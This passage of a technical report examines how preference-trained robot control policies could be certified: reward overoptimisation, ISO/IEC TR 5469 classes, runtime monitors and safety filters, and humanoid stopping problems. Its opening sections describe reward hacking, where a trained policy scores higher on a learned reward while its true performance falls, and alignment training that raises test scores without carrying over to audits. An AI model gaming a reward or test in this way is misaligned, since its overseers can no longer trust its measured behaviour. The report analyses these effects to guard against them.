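where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the original model's, and a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b). At twice that distance the whole gain has gone, and beyond it the answers are worse than before training started. In their experiments with reinforcement learning, a penalty for drifting did not noticeably improve the true score at a given distance, although the researchers caution that this may depend on the settings.

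In place of the large model, the bench robot's developer would need a measurement that training never uses, such as the distance between the gripper and the hand in a motion-capture laboratory. Plotting that distance throughout training lets the developer stop near the peak and gives an assessor good evidence. A rising reward alone does not rule out that the robot became more dangerous. ISO/IEC TR 5469 similarly mentions "reward hacking" and warns that a model can finish training successfully and still be a poor product.

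**Better test scores may not carry over.** In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tried several ways of improving the behaviour of its language model, Claude. Training Claude directly on cases like those in a test of fictional dilemmas improved its score on that test but not its results in separate audits. Training it to advise people on ethical dilemmas carried over much better, reducing its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is very different from the situations in the test.

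So the result depends on the training data, and good transfer is possible but not yet reliable. Jack Lindsey (December 2026), writing for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update*, concluded that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The closest result for a robot is that SafeVLA's cost rose when Zhang and colleagues altered the colours in the scene, although that policy had learned from a cost signal rather than preference data.

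An assessor should be most suspicious when the developer trained and tested on the same kinds of scene. The result by Kutasov and colleagues suggests a simple precaution, which is to have a separate team use the hazard table to build test scenes that the training team never sees. IEC 61508 already calls for independence between developers and assessors, so this would not be an unusual request.

Braband and Schäbe would treat such errors differently. They regard a trained model as a statistical one and would give it part of the budget for random dangerous failures, so the policy's mistakes would be added to hardware failures such as a worn relay. This is reasonable for a small classifier like the one in their worked example, which sorts objects into "left" and "right" by a single number. The maker has to disclose the model to the assessor, show that the training data represents real use, and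 calculate the error probability well, with more weight on the more important errors. A preference-trained VLA model meets the first condition if the maker cooperates. It is a long way from meeting the other two, because comparisons do not label individual movements as errors.

### Usage levels and technology classes in TR 5469

TR 5469 contains no requirements, so nobody can be certified to it. But it is the functional safety and AI committees' main attempt to describe how the two fields could fit together. It classifies AI by the role the AI plays and by how well developers can provide evidence for it.

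There are six usage levels. The examples below apply them to the bench robot.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example at the bench |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of a safety-related system, where it can make decisions automatically | The policy draws the arm back from a hand, and there is no scanner |
| A2 | Part of a safety-related system, but makes no such decisions | A network checks whether the force sensor is drifting |
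| B1 | Helps to develop a safety function that can make decisions automatically | A vision-language model rates clips to train the A1 policy |
| B2 | Helps to develop one that cannot | A model labels training data for the sensor check |
| C | Not part of a safety function, but can affect one indirectly | The policy triggers the scanner's stop more or less often |
| D | Not part of a safety function and cannot affect one | The policy runs on a separate computer, and the stop works the same way whatever the policy does |

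The technology class depends on the available evidence. Class I is AI that developers can build and review under existing functional safety standards. A linear formula whose coefficients an engineer chose by hand is one example. Class II does not fully fit those standards, but developers can identify the properties it needs and find additional methods to achieve them. For Class III, no known set of properties and methods would reduce the risk enough.

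One product usually contains several classes. The C++ libraries under a neural network can be Class I, while the network itself is more likely to be Class II or III. There is no accepted route for Class III at levels A1 to C. At level D, the class does not matter and the existing standards are enough. Level D is also the only level at which the AI may keep learning during operation.

### Where the bench robot's policy belongs

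If the policy itself protects the worker, its usage level is A1. Its class is harder to establish. TR 5469 gives the example of a warehouse robot that also has a learned component in a safety function, and places that component in Class II. Cameras feed a network that estimates the distance to every point in the scene. Conventional software turns the distances into a three-dimensional view, checks whether anything is too close and, if so, stops the motors.

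The bench robot's policy is much harder to check than this network. An engineer can put a box two metres from the camera and compare the network's estimate with a tape measure. A handover has no such reference, because many different movements are acceptable and some depend on what the worker does next. TR 5469 says that reliable test oracles, the sources of information that determine whether a test has passed, are difficult to construct for some systems, including those trained by reinforcement learning. It suggests, among other options, redesigning the system so that the learned part no longer influences the risk directly, which would move it to level C.

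On present evidence, a preference-trained VLA model in this role belongs in Class III. A maker could argue for Class II by narrowing the function, for instance to "keep the gripper at least 100 mm from any hand unless the worker is reaching for the part". An engineer can measure that distance, but the maker would still have to show that the policy maintains it in all the lighting, clothing and postures at the bench. Preference data would be a minor part of that argument.

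With a scanner and a safety controller above the policy, the usage level is either C or D. TR 5469 lists AI that affects the demand rate on a safety system, meaning how often the safety function has to act, as an example of level C. A careless policy moves towards people more often than a careful one, so it triggers the scanner's stop more often. Taken literally, the example puts the policy at level C, where a Class III component has no accepted route either.

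To reach level D, the maker has to show that the stop does not depend on the policy. Separate hardware is only part of this, because the policy can also change how often the stop has to act. Some single-channel designs rely on self-tests that run much more often than the stop is needed. If the designer assumed one demand an hour and a retrained policy causes one a minute, the calculated failure rate may no longer hold. A designer can remove that dependence by assuming that the stop could have to act at every handover, at the arm's highest speed and with its heaviest load. Preference training can then reduce nuisance stops and make the robot more pleasant to work beside, and the safety calculation does not have to include it.

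A note to level C includes AI that clearly provides additional risk reduction and whose failure is not critical. This describes the hopes for preference training quite well, so makers may want to rely on it. They would still have the Class III problem, and they would need evidence that the training clearly provides additional risk reduction.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, Ladkin (2024) doubts that TR 5469 suits controllers. He points out that TR 5469 describes AI as a model that holds knowledge and an algorithm that consults it, for example to make a prediction. A learned controller, by contrast, sends commands to motors, and those commands change what its sensors record next. One of his examples is a NASA fighter aircraft whose neural network changed the commands to its control surfaces so that pilots could fly it when some of those surfaces were not working. Ladkin concludes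 that the considerations in TR 5469 do not automatically apply to such systems.

Ladkin acknowledges that "prediction" is only an example in that passage, so his objection does not rule out using the classification. But both worked examples in TR 5469 are about perception, one of pedestrians and the other of distances. Neither shows how to assess a network that chooses movements, like the bench robot's.

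### The three stages applied to preference training

For AI that existing standards do not fully cover, TR 5469 divides the work into three stages: acquiring data, inducing knowledge from the data and from people, and processing inputs to generate outputs. This three-stage realisation principle is not a development schedule. For each stage, the developer chooses desirable properties, breaks them down into topics, finds methods for each topic and sets criteria for accepting the results. The developer then makes an overall argument, for example in a safety case, for why meeting all the criteria makes the risk acceptable.

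Preference training fits the three stages well. In the first, the developer records clips and collects answers. TR 5469 illustrates the level of detail with an example in which two people independently mark the lane boundaries in each road image and a third also marks a random 10%. At the bench, two raters could judge every pair and a third one pair in ten. The developer would set a minimum agreement rate for each hazard, since an average over all pairs could hide very low agreement about sharp edges.

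The developer also has to relate the data to the hazard analysis, and TR 5469 lists four things to check. For the risk of a sharp part presented to a hand, they become:

1. Does the data include this hazard at all?
2. Does it cover the reasonable variations, such as long and short brackets, bare and gloved hands, and workers who reach early?
3. Is there enough varied data for each of them?
4. Does the result stay the same when something irrelevant changes, such as the colour of the bench?

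In the second stage, the developer fits a reward model or adjusts the policy directly. The criteria could include the reward model's accuracy on new comparisons for each hazard and a stopping rule based on a separate measurement. In the third stage, the frozen policy controls the arm, and the criteria have to concern what the arm does, such as how close it comes to a hand in scenes built by a separate team. Good results from the first two stages make a good policy more likely, but they cannot replace results from the third. ISO and IEC warn that even a well-designed dataset does not guarantee that training will produce the intended behaviour for each risk.

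Some safety researchers would give up the fixed link between integrity levels and techniques. *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, a paper from the German ExamAI project (2022), argues that such simple rules can hardly work for machine learning. It proposes that developers choose measures individually and argue in an assurance case, or safety case, that these are sufficient. The project discussed the idea with people from industry, German accident insurers and standards committees. An assurance case could include rater instructions and agreement rates, which have no row in the current tables. However, assessors would have to judge more of the argument themselves, with fewer fixed criteria.

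### The successor, TS 22440

ISO/IEC TS 22440 is meant to turn this guidance into something an assessor can apply. DIN lists Part 1 as requirements (in *Artificial intelligence*) and Part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples of application. All three parts cover AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI-controlled machine, and AI as a development tool. The ISO/IEC committee on AI and the IEC committee on functional safety are writing the specification through a joint working group, according to BSI, the British standards body.

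The committee ballot on Part 3 closed on 10 April 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, IEC's project record. The ballot was on a committee draft, so the text can still change. IET, the British engineering institution, reported on the draft after a session at the 2026 European Robotics Forum, describing an approach with five elements: fault analysis, mitigation, testing, statistical performance assessment, and monitoring. The faults include insufficient data, data drift, limitations in the model's design, and problems in how the system interacts with its surroundings.

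Under this approach, the maker must assess performance statistically, with stated confidence levels and representative data. For the bench robot, a claim such as "evaluators preferred the new policy in 92% of pairs" would not be enough, because it doesn't include a rate of dangerous behaviour or a confidence level for that rate. Monitoring continues after release, and the draft includes an AI monitor that detects when performance worsens.

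The draft scope of IEC 61508-1 refers to TS 22440 for everything in Class II. If the third edition is published with that scope before TS 22440, the parent standard for a maker with a Class II component will depend on an unfinished document. A maker whose policy is in Class III will need to keep it separate from the safety function, whichever document comes first.

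## Runtime monitors around an uncertified policy

A maker can keep a learned policy out of the safety function and still let it choose every movement, as long as a simpler system, called a runtime monitor, can stop any movement that becomes dangerous. The monitor checks the robot's speed, force or distance from people many times a second, and overrides or stops the policy when the robot reaches a fixed limit. An assessor examines the monitor and confirms its performance level, but the policy remains unrated.

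### From Simplex to robot safety controllers

The design goes back to Simplex, a software architecture from the 1990s for controlling industrial processes. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), it pairs an uncertified advanced controller with a simpler baseline controller. A decision module switches to the baseline controller when safety requires it. Only the baseline controller and the decision module need certification.

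In the traditional form, the baseline controller keeps control after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to return control to a neural network and retrain it during operation. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that checks during operation can replace proving in advance that the baseline controller is safe. *SOTER on ROS* (2020) brought the approach to the Robot Operating System, a common software platform for robots.

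The uncertified controller can be a person. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, levelled the wings and pulled up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. It reacted to the aircraft's path and needed no information about the pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses this case to introduce run time assurance, the general name for such designs.

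Robot safety controllers follow the same plan, but their baseline controller usually only stops the robot. On the bench robot, the policy's computer sends movement commands to the motors. A separate safety controller reads the scanner, the joint speeds and the force sensor. It can brake the arm and cut its power, but it cannot finish the handover. Two of the safety functions in the 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1 are monitors of this kind: speed and separation monitoring, and power and force limiting. According to *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (2026), the 2011 edition mentioned them only briefly.

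Researchers still choose this design for robots that run much larger models. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda from October, bases safety during operation on Simplex because engineers cannot anticipate every behaviour through design, testing and verification.

### Why the policy needs no integrity level

Suppose the hazard is that the arm hits the worker while swinging from the rack to the bench, and the protection has to meet PL d. The argument for leaving the policy unrated runs as follows:

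1. The arm can hit the worker only if it is still moving when they meet.
2. A working monitor stops the arm before they meet, whatever movement the policy has commanded.
3. The arm can therefore hit the worker only when the monitor has failed.
4. The monitor fails dangerously less than once in a million hours, which is the PL d limit.
5. The protection therefore meets its target even with the worst possible policy.

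The argument doesn't depend on how the policy learned, so the assessor doesn't need its training data, rater agreement or test hours. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when the main controller changes. This matters a lot for a VLA model that its maker retrains every few months, because new weights would otherwise restart the count of test hours.

The second step carries most of the weight, and it is true only under four conditions.

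The monitor has to be independent of the policy. If both use the same camera, a smear on the lens can hide a worker from both. The monitor can also depend on the policy through its settings. Many scanners have several protective fields, such as a small one for slow movement and a larger one for fast movement, and another device selects which one is active. If the policy's computer makes that selection, an error in the policy can shrink the field while the arm is moving fast, so the selection has to come from a safety-rated speed measurement.

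Every measurement the monitor uses has to come from a rated sensor. A controller that meets PL e cannot make up for an unrated camera that fails to detect the worker.

The robot also needs a safe state that the monitor can bring it to. EN 60204-1, the standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three ways to stop. Category 0 cuts the power at once, category 1 brakes first and then cuts it, and category 2 brakes and leaves the power on. An arm holding a heavy casting may need category 1 and a gripper that stays closed without power. Robots that fall over when they lose power need a different approach, as *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) discusses.

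Finally, the monitor has to act while a safe manoeuvre is still possible, which is usually well before the system reaches the limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of two aircraft that must stay 30 metres apart. At 31 metres they still obey the rule, but if they are closing fast, no manoeuvre can stop them from breaking it.

Hobbs and colleagues add that run time assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the main controller. This is consistent with the argument, which covers only the harms the monitor can prevent. A poor policy can still cause other harms, and it relies on the monitor more often.

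### How far away the robot has to stop

Speed and separation monitoring applies this argument to distance. The safety controller measures how far the nearest person is from the robot and slows or stops the robot before the two can meet. The protective separation distance is

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + ½ × v_r × t_s + C

where v_h is the person's speed, v_r is the robot's speed, t_r is the time from detection to the start of braking, t_s is the braking time, and C is an allowance for measurement errors and for a hand that reaches ahead of the detected body.

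Suppose the worker walks towards the bench at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards the worker at 1.0 m/s. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds and the arm takes another 0.4 seconds to stop.

- The worker walks for the whole 0.5 seconds and covers 0.8 m.
- The arm covers 0.1 m at full speed before it starts to brake.
- While braking, its average speed is 0.5 m/s, so it covers another 0.2 m.
- The allowances add 0.2 m.

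The total is 0.8 + 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.3 m. If the scanner detects the worker closer than 1.3 m, the arm might not stop in time.

The distance has to be calculated from the braking time with the heaviest part the policy could pick up, not a typical one. If a heavy part lengthens braking to 0.5 seconds, the distance grows to 1.51 m. A field set at 1.3 m after testing with an empty gripper would then be 0.21 m too short, and the policy could pick up that part at any time.

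The same formula can also give the highest safe speed at a measured distance. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, write it as

v_max = √(v_h² + (a × t_r)² + 2a × (d − C)) − a × t_r − v_h

where d is the distance and a is the braking deceleration. An arm that stops from 1.0 m/s in 0.4 seconds decelerates at 2.5 m/s². With d at 1.3 m, the formula returns 1.0 m/s, as it should. At 0.78 m the arm may move at 0.5 m/s, and at 0.56 m it may move at 0.25 m/s. Below 0.36 m it may not move at all, because the worker could cover the remaining distance before the arm had even begun to brake.

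Separation monitoring alone would rule out the close handovers that the factory wanted from the bench robot. A sensible alternative would be for the robot to stop at arm's length and let the worker take the part from a motionless gripper.

The rule can also make a robot much slower when people are often nearby. In a 15,000-second simulation by Parma and colleagues, an arm that followed the classical limit averaged 15% of its planned speed and completed only 41 laps of its task. A controller that used the person's measured acceleration to predict the smallest gap, and could also steer around the person, completed 994 laps. However, it strayed from the planned path, which could mean hitting a fixture or confusing the worker. Limiting how far the arm could stray cut the average path error by 63%.

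Preference training may reduce the number of stops, but it does not shorten S, because the monitor has to work for any policy.

### When contact is allowed

Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps it below the level that causes injury. The force-triggered stop specified for the bench robot is one example. The designer also limits speed, because impact energy rises with the square of speed. An arm with a moving mass of 10 kg has 5 joules of kinetic energy at 1.0 m/s and about 0.3 joules at 0.25 m/s.

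An integrator can combine the two methods. The arm moves quickly between the rack and the bench under separation monitoring, then slows to a low, monitored speed with a low force limit for the handover. Both limits apply regardless of what the policy outputs. They do not cover semantic hazards, such as the robot gently placing a hot bolt in someone's open palm.

### Filters that correct the policy's movements

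A stop is a crude response to an arm that is about to brush against a box. Researchers have therefore developed filters that change the policy's movement just enough to keep it safe. Most of these use a control barrier function, a number h that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. For the bench robot, h could be the distance between the gripper and a hand, minus the 0.10 m that the gripper has to keep. The filter allows only movements for which

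dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where dh/dt is the rate at which h changes and α is a positive constant that the designer chooses.

With α at 2 per second and the gripper 0.30 m from the hand, h is 0.20, so the gripper may approach at no more than 0.4 m/s. At 0.15 m, h is 0.05 and the limit is 0.1 m/s. At 0.10 m, the gripper may not come any closer. If the hand stays still and the robot always obeys the condition, h can shrink towards zero but never falls below it, so a robot that starts in the safe set stays in it, a property called forward invariance.

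Many movements satisfy the condition, and the filter chooses the one nearest to the policy's proposal. It does this by solving a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers can solve in milliseconds:

minimise ‖u − u_policy‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where u is the movement that the robot carries out. Suppose the gripper is 0.30 m from the hand and the policy proposes 0.5 m/s towards it and 0.3 m/s sideways. The filter reduces the approach to 0.4 m/s and leaves the sideways movement unchanged. If the policy had proposed 0.3 m/s towards the hand, the filter would have changed nothing.

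*VLSA* (December 2025) applied this to VLA models without retraining them. Before the robot moves, a vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the single most critical obstacle, such as "red milk carton". A detector locates it in the image, depth cameras measure its surface, and the program fits the smallest ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) around the measured points. Another ellipsoid encloses the gripper, and h measures the separation between the two ellipsoids.

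The researchers also built SafeLIBERO, a set of 1,600 simulated episodes with obstacles near the target or in the robot's path. They reported that obstacle avoidance improved by more than 50% and task success by nearly 10%.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended the protection in September to the whole arm and whatever it is holding. Their filter divides the workspace into small cells and marks the occupied ones. It then solves Poisson's equation, which physicists use for electric fields and heat, to get a smooth h that is zero on every obstacle's surface and positive in free space. It applies the barrier condition at hundreds of points on the arm and the held object. They compared the two filters on the same VLA model, π0.5, over all 1,600 episodes:

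| | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed | Tasks completed without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| With the VLSA filter | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| With the VLPSA filter | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

VLPSA had a third as many collisions as VLSA but completed fewer tasks, and the two completed about the same number of tasks safely. Without protection for the held object, the share of collision-free episodes fell from 91.2% to 76.7%. In the comparison, the simulator gave VLSA the correct obstacle, which removed any error the vision-language model could have made in choosing it.

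These are large gains for a method that does not change the policy's weights. Yet collisions still occurred in about 9% of episodes, even though the filter's mathematics rules them out. Wilkinson and colleagues attribute these collisions to obstacles the cameras missed, held objects that slipped in the gripper, and an artefact of the simulator's contact handling. The first two can also happen at a real bench.

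### What the mathematical guarantee depends on

*VLSA* explicitly assumes that the vision-language model has chosen the right obstacle and that the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. Under these assumptions, it proves that the gripper cannot hit the obstacle. The proof therefore covers a worker's hand only if the model selects the hand as the obstacle and the ellipsoid encloses all of it.

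An error at any stage between the camera and the ellipsoid can leave a person's hand unprotected. If the vision-language model names the milk carton instead of the hand, the filter doesn't protect the hand. To remove stray measurements, the program discards the 20% of points farthest from the object's centre. On an outstretched hand, those points could be the fingertips. The ellipsoid would then end at the knuckles, and the filter would correctly keep the gripper away from the ellipsoid while allowing it to hit the fingers.

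VLPSA avoids every occupied cell, so it does not need to identify obstacles. But the robot has to touch the part it picks up, so on the physical arm an object detector finds the part and the program clears that area from the map. If the detector's box around a bracket also contained the worker's thumb, the thumb could disappear from the map. Wilkinson and colleagues' guarantee holds only if the perception system gives a conservative bound on every obstacle. They showed the physical robot avoiding a person and a ball that repeatedly entered its workspace, which demonstrates that the method is fast enough but does not establish a failure rate.

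Moving obstacles add a timing problem. The filter in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) updates the obstacle's position every five control steps, or about every quarter of a second. The test obstacles moved at 50 mm/s, so they travelled about 12 mm between updates. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s would travel 400 mm in that time. The filter reduced the share of simulated episodes with a collision from 65.62% to 27.27%. A physical arm touched the hazard in 3 of 16 episodes with the filter and 11 of 16 without it. Agarwal treats these reductions as empirical because the standard proof assumes exact geometry and a stationary hazard.

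The quadratic program may also have no solution, for example when a hand approaches faster than the arm can retreat. Agarwal's filter then carries out the policy's original movement, which is the opposite of what an assessor would want. The controller by Parma and colleagues instead brakes as hard as the motors allow. Braking may not prevent contact either, but the maker can state in advance what the robot will do and test it.

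Certification requires adding the failure rates of the filter and the network that locates the hand. Suppose the filter's calculation is perfect, but the network misses the hand once in 100,000 handovers, while the policy is moving towards it. At 37.5 handovers an hour, that is 3.75 × 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures per hour, 375 times the PL d limit. The proof cannot reduce this rate because it takes the network's output as given. The maker would also have to show that the true miss rate is as low as one in 100,000, which brings back the testing problem that the monitor was supposed to avoid.

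*LeanSafeHRC* (Rashid, 2026) takes a similar approach to the monitor's own program. The monitor's rules are functions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, so the proofs apply to the same functions that run on the robot. This could remove programming mistakes from the decision to stop, which is useful evidence against systematic failures. The proofs don't cover the measurements or the safety thresholds, so a wrong distance can still lead the monitor to a wrong decision even when its calculations are correct.

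An integrator can still use a filter with unrated cameras, as long as a rated stop backs it up. The filter prevents many collisions with boxes and fixtures and reduces the number of stops, while the safety argument relies on the rated stop alone. To serve as the safety function, the filter would need rated distance measurements, a rated computer and a defined reaction when it finds no solution.

### Rated sensors that cover three dimensions

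Until recently, most rated distance sensing on mobile robots came from laser scanners that cover a single horizontal plane, usually at leg height. In *Sonair ADAR One 3D ultrasonic sensor is now safety-certified* (Wessling, 2026), the chief executive of the Norwegian company Sonair explains that such a scanner detects a person's legs but misses someone leaning in towards the robot, which is what the worker does at the bench. Integrators compensate with larger distances and lower speeds.

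Sonair's own sensor uses ultrasound to cover a space of 180° by 180°, and the company already sells it for industrial robots. exida's *EC Type-Examination Certificate* (2026), dated 29 June, confirms that the sensor meets PL d in a Category 2 design and is suitable for functions up to SIL 2. The sensor's parts fail dangerously about 3 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, but its self-tests detect 95% of those failures, so the certificate lists a PFH of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

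Adding the earlier illustrative figures for the safety controller (1 × 10⁻⁷) and the brakes (3 × 10⁻⁷) brings the total for the complete stop to 5.5 × 10⁻⁷, which is within PL d. If the integrator had to meet the new robot standard's single-channel limit of 4.43 × 10⁻⁷, that total would be too high, and the bench robot would need better brakes or a second channel. exida also requires the integrator to verify the safety function as a whole.

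The failure rate was only part of the assessment. Sonair's chief executive told Wessling that people underestimate the development evidence, failure analysis and validation tests, and that the documents ran to many thousands of pages. The usual tests for this type of sensor are designed for sensors that use light, so the company had to define test objects by how they reflect sound. Sonair claims to be the first to certify an ultrasonic sensor to these standards, but Pepperl+Fuchs also advertises a Category 3 ultrasonic system for PL d that monitors three-dimensional spaces.

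In All About Industries, the company says the sensor checks the space around a robot separately from cameras, AI systems and motion controllers. This independence is part of its appeal. The sensor could stop the bench robot when someone leans in, even if the VLA model's cameras miss them.

The certified safety function detects a person, body part or hazardous object in a protective zone and brings the machine to a safe state. This would not be enough to restore the guarantee of a barrier-function filter, which needs the continuous distance from every part of the arm to the person's hand. The certificate does not describe such a measurement. Parma and colleagues report that manufacturers have begun to offer certified systems that track people in real time, following a 2022 technical specification for camera-based protective devices. Such a system would suit the filter better, provided that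 its rating covered the position and accuracy the filter uses and not just the presence of a person.

### What interventions do to the policy

A filter keeps the robot safe by moving it somewhere the policy did not choose. If the training data contains no similar positions, the policy may be unable to continue. In *Intervention-Robust VLA*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured this in November on a physical arm. They trained two VLA models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5, to put a sponge in a basket and close a drawer, then placed an obstacle on the direct path.

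Without a filter, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5 hit the obstacle in every run. With a filter based on *VLSA*, neither hit it in any run, but π0.5's completion rate fell from 30% on one task and 45% on the other to 5% on both. GR00T N1.5 completed 40% of runs with the filter. The filter pushed the arm off the path shown in the demonstrations, and the models often failed to recover.

The researchers then changed the demonstrations but kept their number the same. In one version, people performed the tasks along varied routes with no obstacles. In another, they steered over or around obstacles that blocked the direct path. With the filter on, the varied routes raised safe task completion to 65–75%, and the obstacle demonstrations raised it to 75–90%. The gain came from variety, since more demonstrations of the direct path would not have shown the models how to continue from positions off that path.

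With the filter off, π0.5 avoided collisions in 80% of sponge runs after training on varied routes and 65% after training on obstacle demonstrations. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%. Better demonstrations had taught the model to work with the filter, but it still needed the filter to avoid collisions reliably. Each result comes from only 20 runs, and even 20 runs without a collision would be compatible with a true collision rate of up to 14% at 95% confidence.

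The same approach could make preference training more useful. If raters compare only undisturbed handovers, the policy learns nothing about what to do after the monitor has stopped the arm halfway. Developers could record clips that begin after a stop or correction and ask raters to compare continuations, such as waiting for the worker to step back and immediately retrying the same movement. The raters' choice would not affect the monitor's rating, but a policy that kept repeating the blocked movement would make the robot useless.

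Braking along the planned path is less disruptive than a detour because the arm stays in positions that the policy has seen. According to Huang and colleagues, this kind of braking becomes too restrictive when the robot has to leave the path to finish the task. At the bench, the worker usually moves away after a few seconds, so waiting may be enough.

Even a well-designed monitor sometimes intervenes unnecessarily. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Architecture for AI Components in Production* describes a project with Hitachi that put several protective measures around a learned controller for a robot arm. In 10,000 simulated scenarios, a worker entered the arm's workspace in different ways. Each measure increased the share of scenarios that ended safely, and the combination worked better than any single measure. In some scenarios, the system intervened even though the controller would have finished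 safely on its own. The researchers judged the resulting loss of productivity acceptable.

### Verifying a small part of the network

A developer could try to verify the network itself instead of surrounding the policy with a monitor. Verification programs can check that a neural network obeys a rule for every input in a given range, but they only work on small networks, and a VLA model is far too large.

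*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) gets around this by splitting the policy in two. A large model reduces the images and the instruction to a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A small network with two layers of 32 units takes this list and readings from simple safety sensors, such as 11 laser distances, and chooses the robot's action.

The researchers verify only the small network. A typical rule is that this network must not choose "forward" when the laser distances show an obstacle directly ahead. The rule has to hold for every list the large model could send, so it holds even if the large model gets the scene completely wrong. This removes the large model from the proof, much as a runtime monitor removes the policy from the safety argument.

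After training, the verifier certified the small network as safe for between 78.9% and 99.4% of possible inputs in simulated tasks with three kinds of robot. For the remaining inputs, a runtime shield checks the chosen action and replaces it if it breaks a rule. With the shield on, the robots broke no rules in the simulated tests, and the shield replaced at most about 1% of actions. In one version, which used an existing VLA model, SmolVLA, as its large part, the success rate fell from 80.1% to 68.2% with the shield on.

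A physical wheeled robot had no collisions in 18 runs with the shield. Without the shield, 27.8% of runs ended in a collision. The robot reached its goal in 61.1% of runs both with and without the shield. The result is encouraging, but 18 runs without a collision are compatible with a collision rate of up to 15%.

"Certified" also means something weaker here than it does to a functional safety assessor. The verifier samples inputs, and with the settings used in simulation, it establishes with 99.99% confidence that at most 0.5% of the certified region breaks a rule. If the robot encountered all certified inputs equally often, up to one decision in 200 could be unsafe. The simulated indoor robot makes four decisions a second, so the bound would allow up to 72 unsafe decisions an hour. The real number may be far lower, but the certificate does not establish that. An exact verifier would give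 a stronger result and might be practical for a network this small with only a few inputs.

An assessor could check more of this design than of an ordinary VLA model. The small network has written rules that the assessor can trace to a hazard table, and its safety inputs are distances that rated sensors could supply. The design could be a reasonable candidate for Class II in the ISO and IEC classification, where existing standards need additional methods. But the rules can only refer to what the safety sensors measure. Corsi and colleagues give the example of a glass cup that should not stand near the edge of a table. A robot cannot recognise that situation from 11 laser distances.

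## Hazards that a monitor cannot detect or stop

A runtime monitor can protect people from an unrated policy only if a sensor can measure the danger and stopping the robot removes it. Stopping a two-legged robot by cutting its power doesn't remove the danger, because the robot falls over. A monitor that measures distance, speed and force can't detect that a robot is handing someone a knife blade first, because all three can be normal.

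### Why a walking robot cannot simply switch off

Suppose the factory replaces the bench robot's wheels with legs. The scanner still detects the worker and the safety controller still commands a stop, but cutting the power now drops a heavy machine onto whoever is beside it. The safe state has to be a balanced standstill, which lasts only as long as the sensors, motors, computer and balance policy keep working. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, four Siemens engineers call this the fail-passive gap.

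In one study, a light curtain and a safety controller guarded a Unitree G1 humanoid that moved small cubes in a cell of 3 m by 1.5 m. The study's comparison is a Siemens emergency stop for ordinary machines with a total PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹, of which 1.45 × 10⁻⁹ comes from two contactors, the switches that cut the power. On the humanoid, a radio link and the balance policy replace the contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for the policy, and the robot's computer is not safety-rated, so the complete stop has no PFH and no performance level, however good the light curtain is.

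It is also slow. The engineers estimate a worst case of about 1.1 seconds from detection to standstill, of which the robot's own stopping takes up to 1.0. That estimate uses the radio delay they measured. With the longest delay the system tolerates, 192 milliseconds, the total is about 1.3 seconds. A worker walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.8 m in the shorter time and 2.0 m in the longer, and the robot may be walking towards the worker.

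A sudden halt can disturb the robot's balance more than its balance policy can correct, so braking harder is not necessarily safer. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot usually has to finish the step before stopping. The engineers interrupted communication in four ways, three times each, and the robot came to a balanced standstill every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but at 95% confidence they are compatible with a fall rate of up to 22%.

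An unnecessary stop only delays a wheeled robot, but it could make a walking robot fall. The engineers therefore suggest limiting how fast the robot walks and how often it stops until better evidence exists. Preference training could teach the robot to keep its distance and so trigger fewer stops, but it would not make any single stop more reliable.

It may also become harder to keep the balance policy separate from the policy that chooses the task. In July, Google DeepMind announced a VLA model that controls entire humanoids, "from feet to fingertips" (Parada, 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*). If a model like this also keeps the robot upright, any update to its handover behaviour could affect its balance.

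### The gaps in the standards and the ISO draft

*A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025) reports the findings of a study group at IEEE, the engineering association. The group found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stays upright without power, and it identified stability as the critical bottleneck. It recommends that ASTM, another standards body, lead on test methods, IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. The group warns that the organisations could otherwise produce conflicting requirements.

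The group also proposes classifying robots by what they can physically do, because nobody can define "humanoid" precisely. On its example scale for movement, a level 1 robot settles into a stable pose when switched off, while a level 2 robot stays upright only through active control, and this difference matters more to an assessor than whether the robot looks human.

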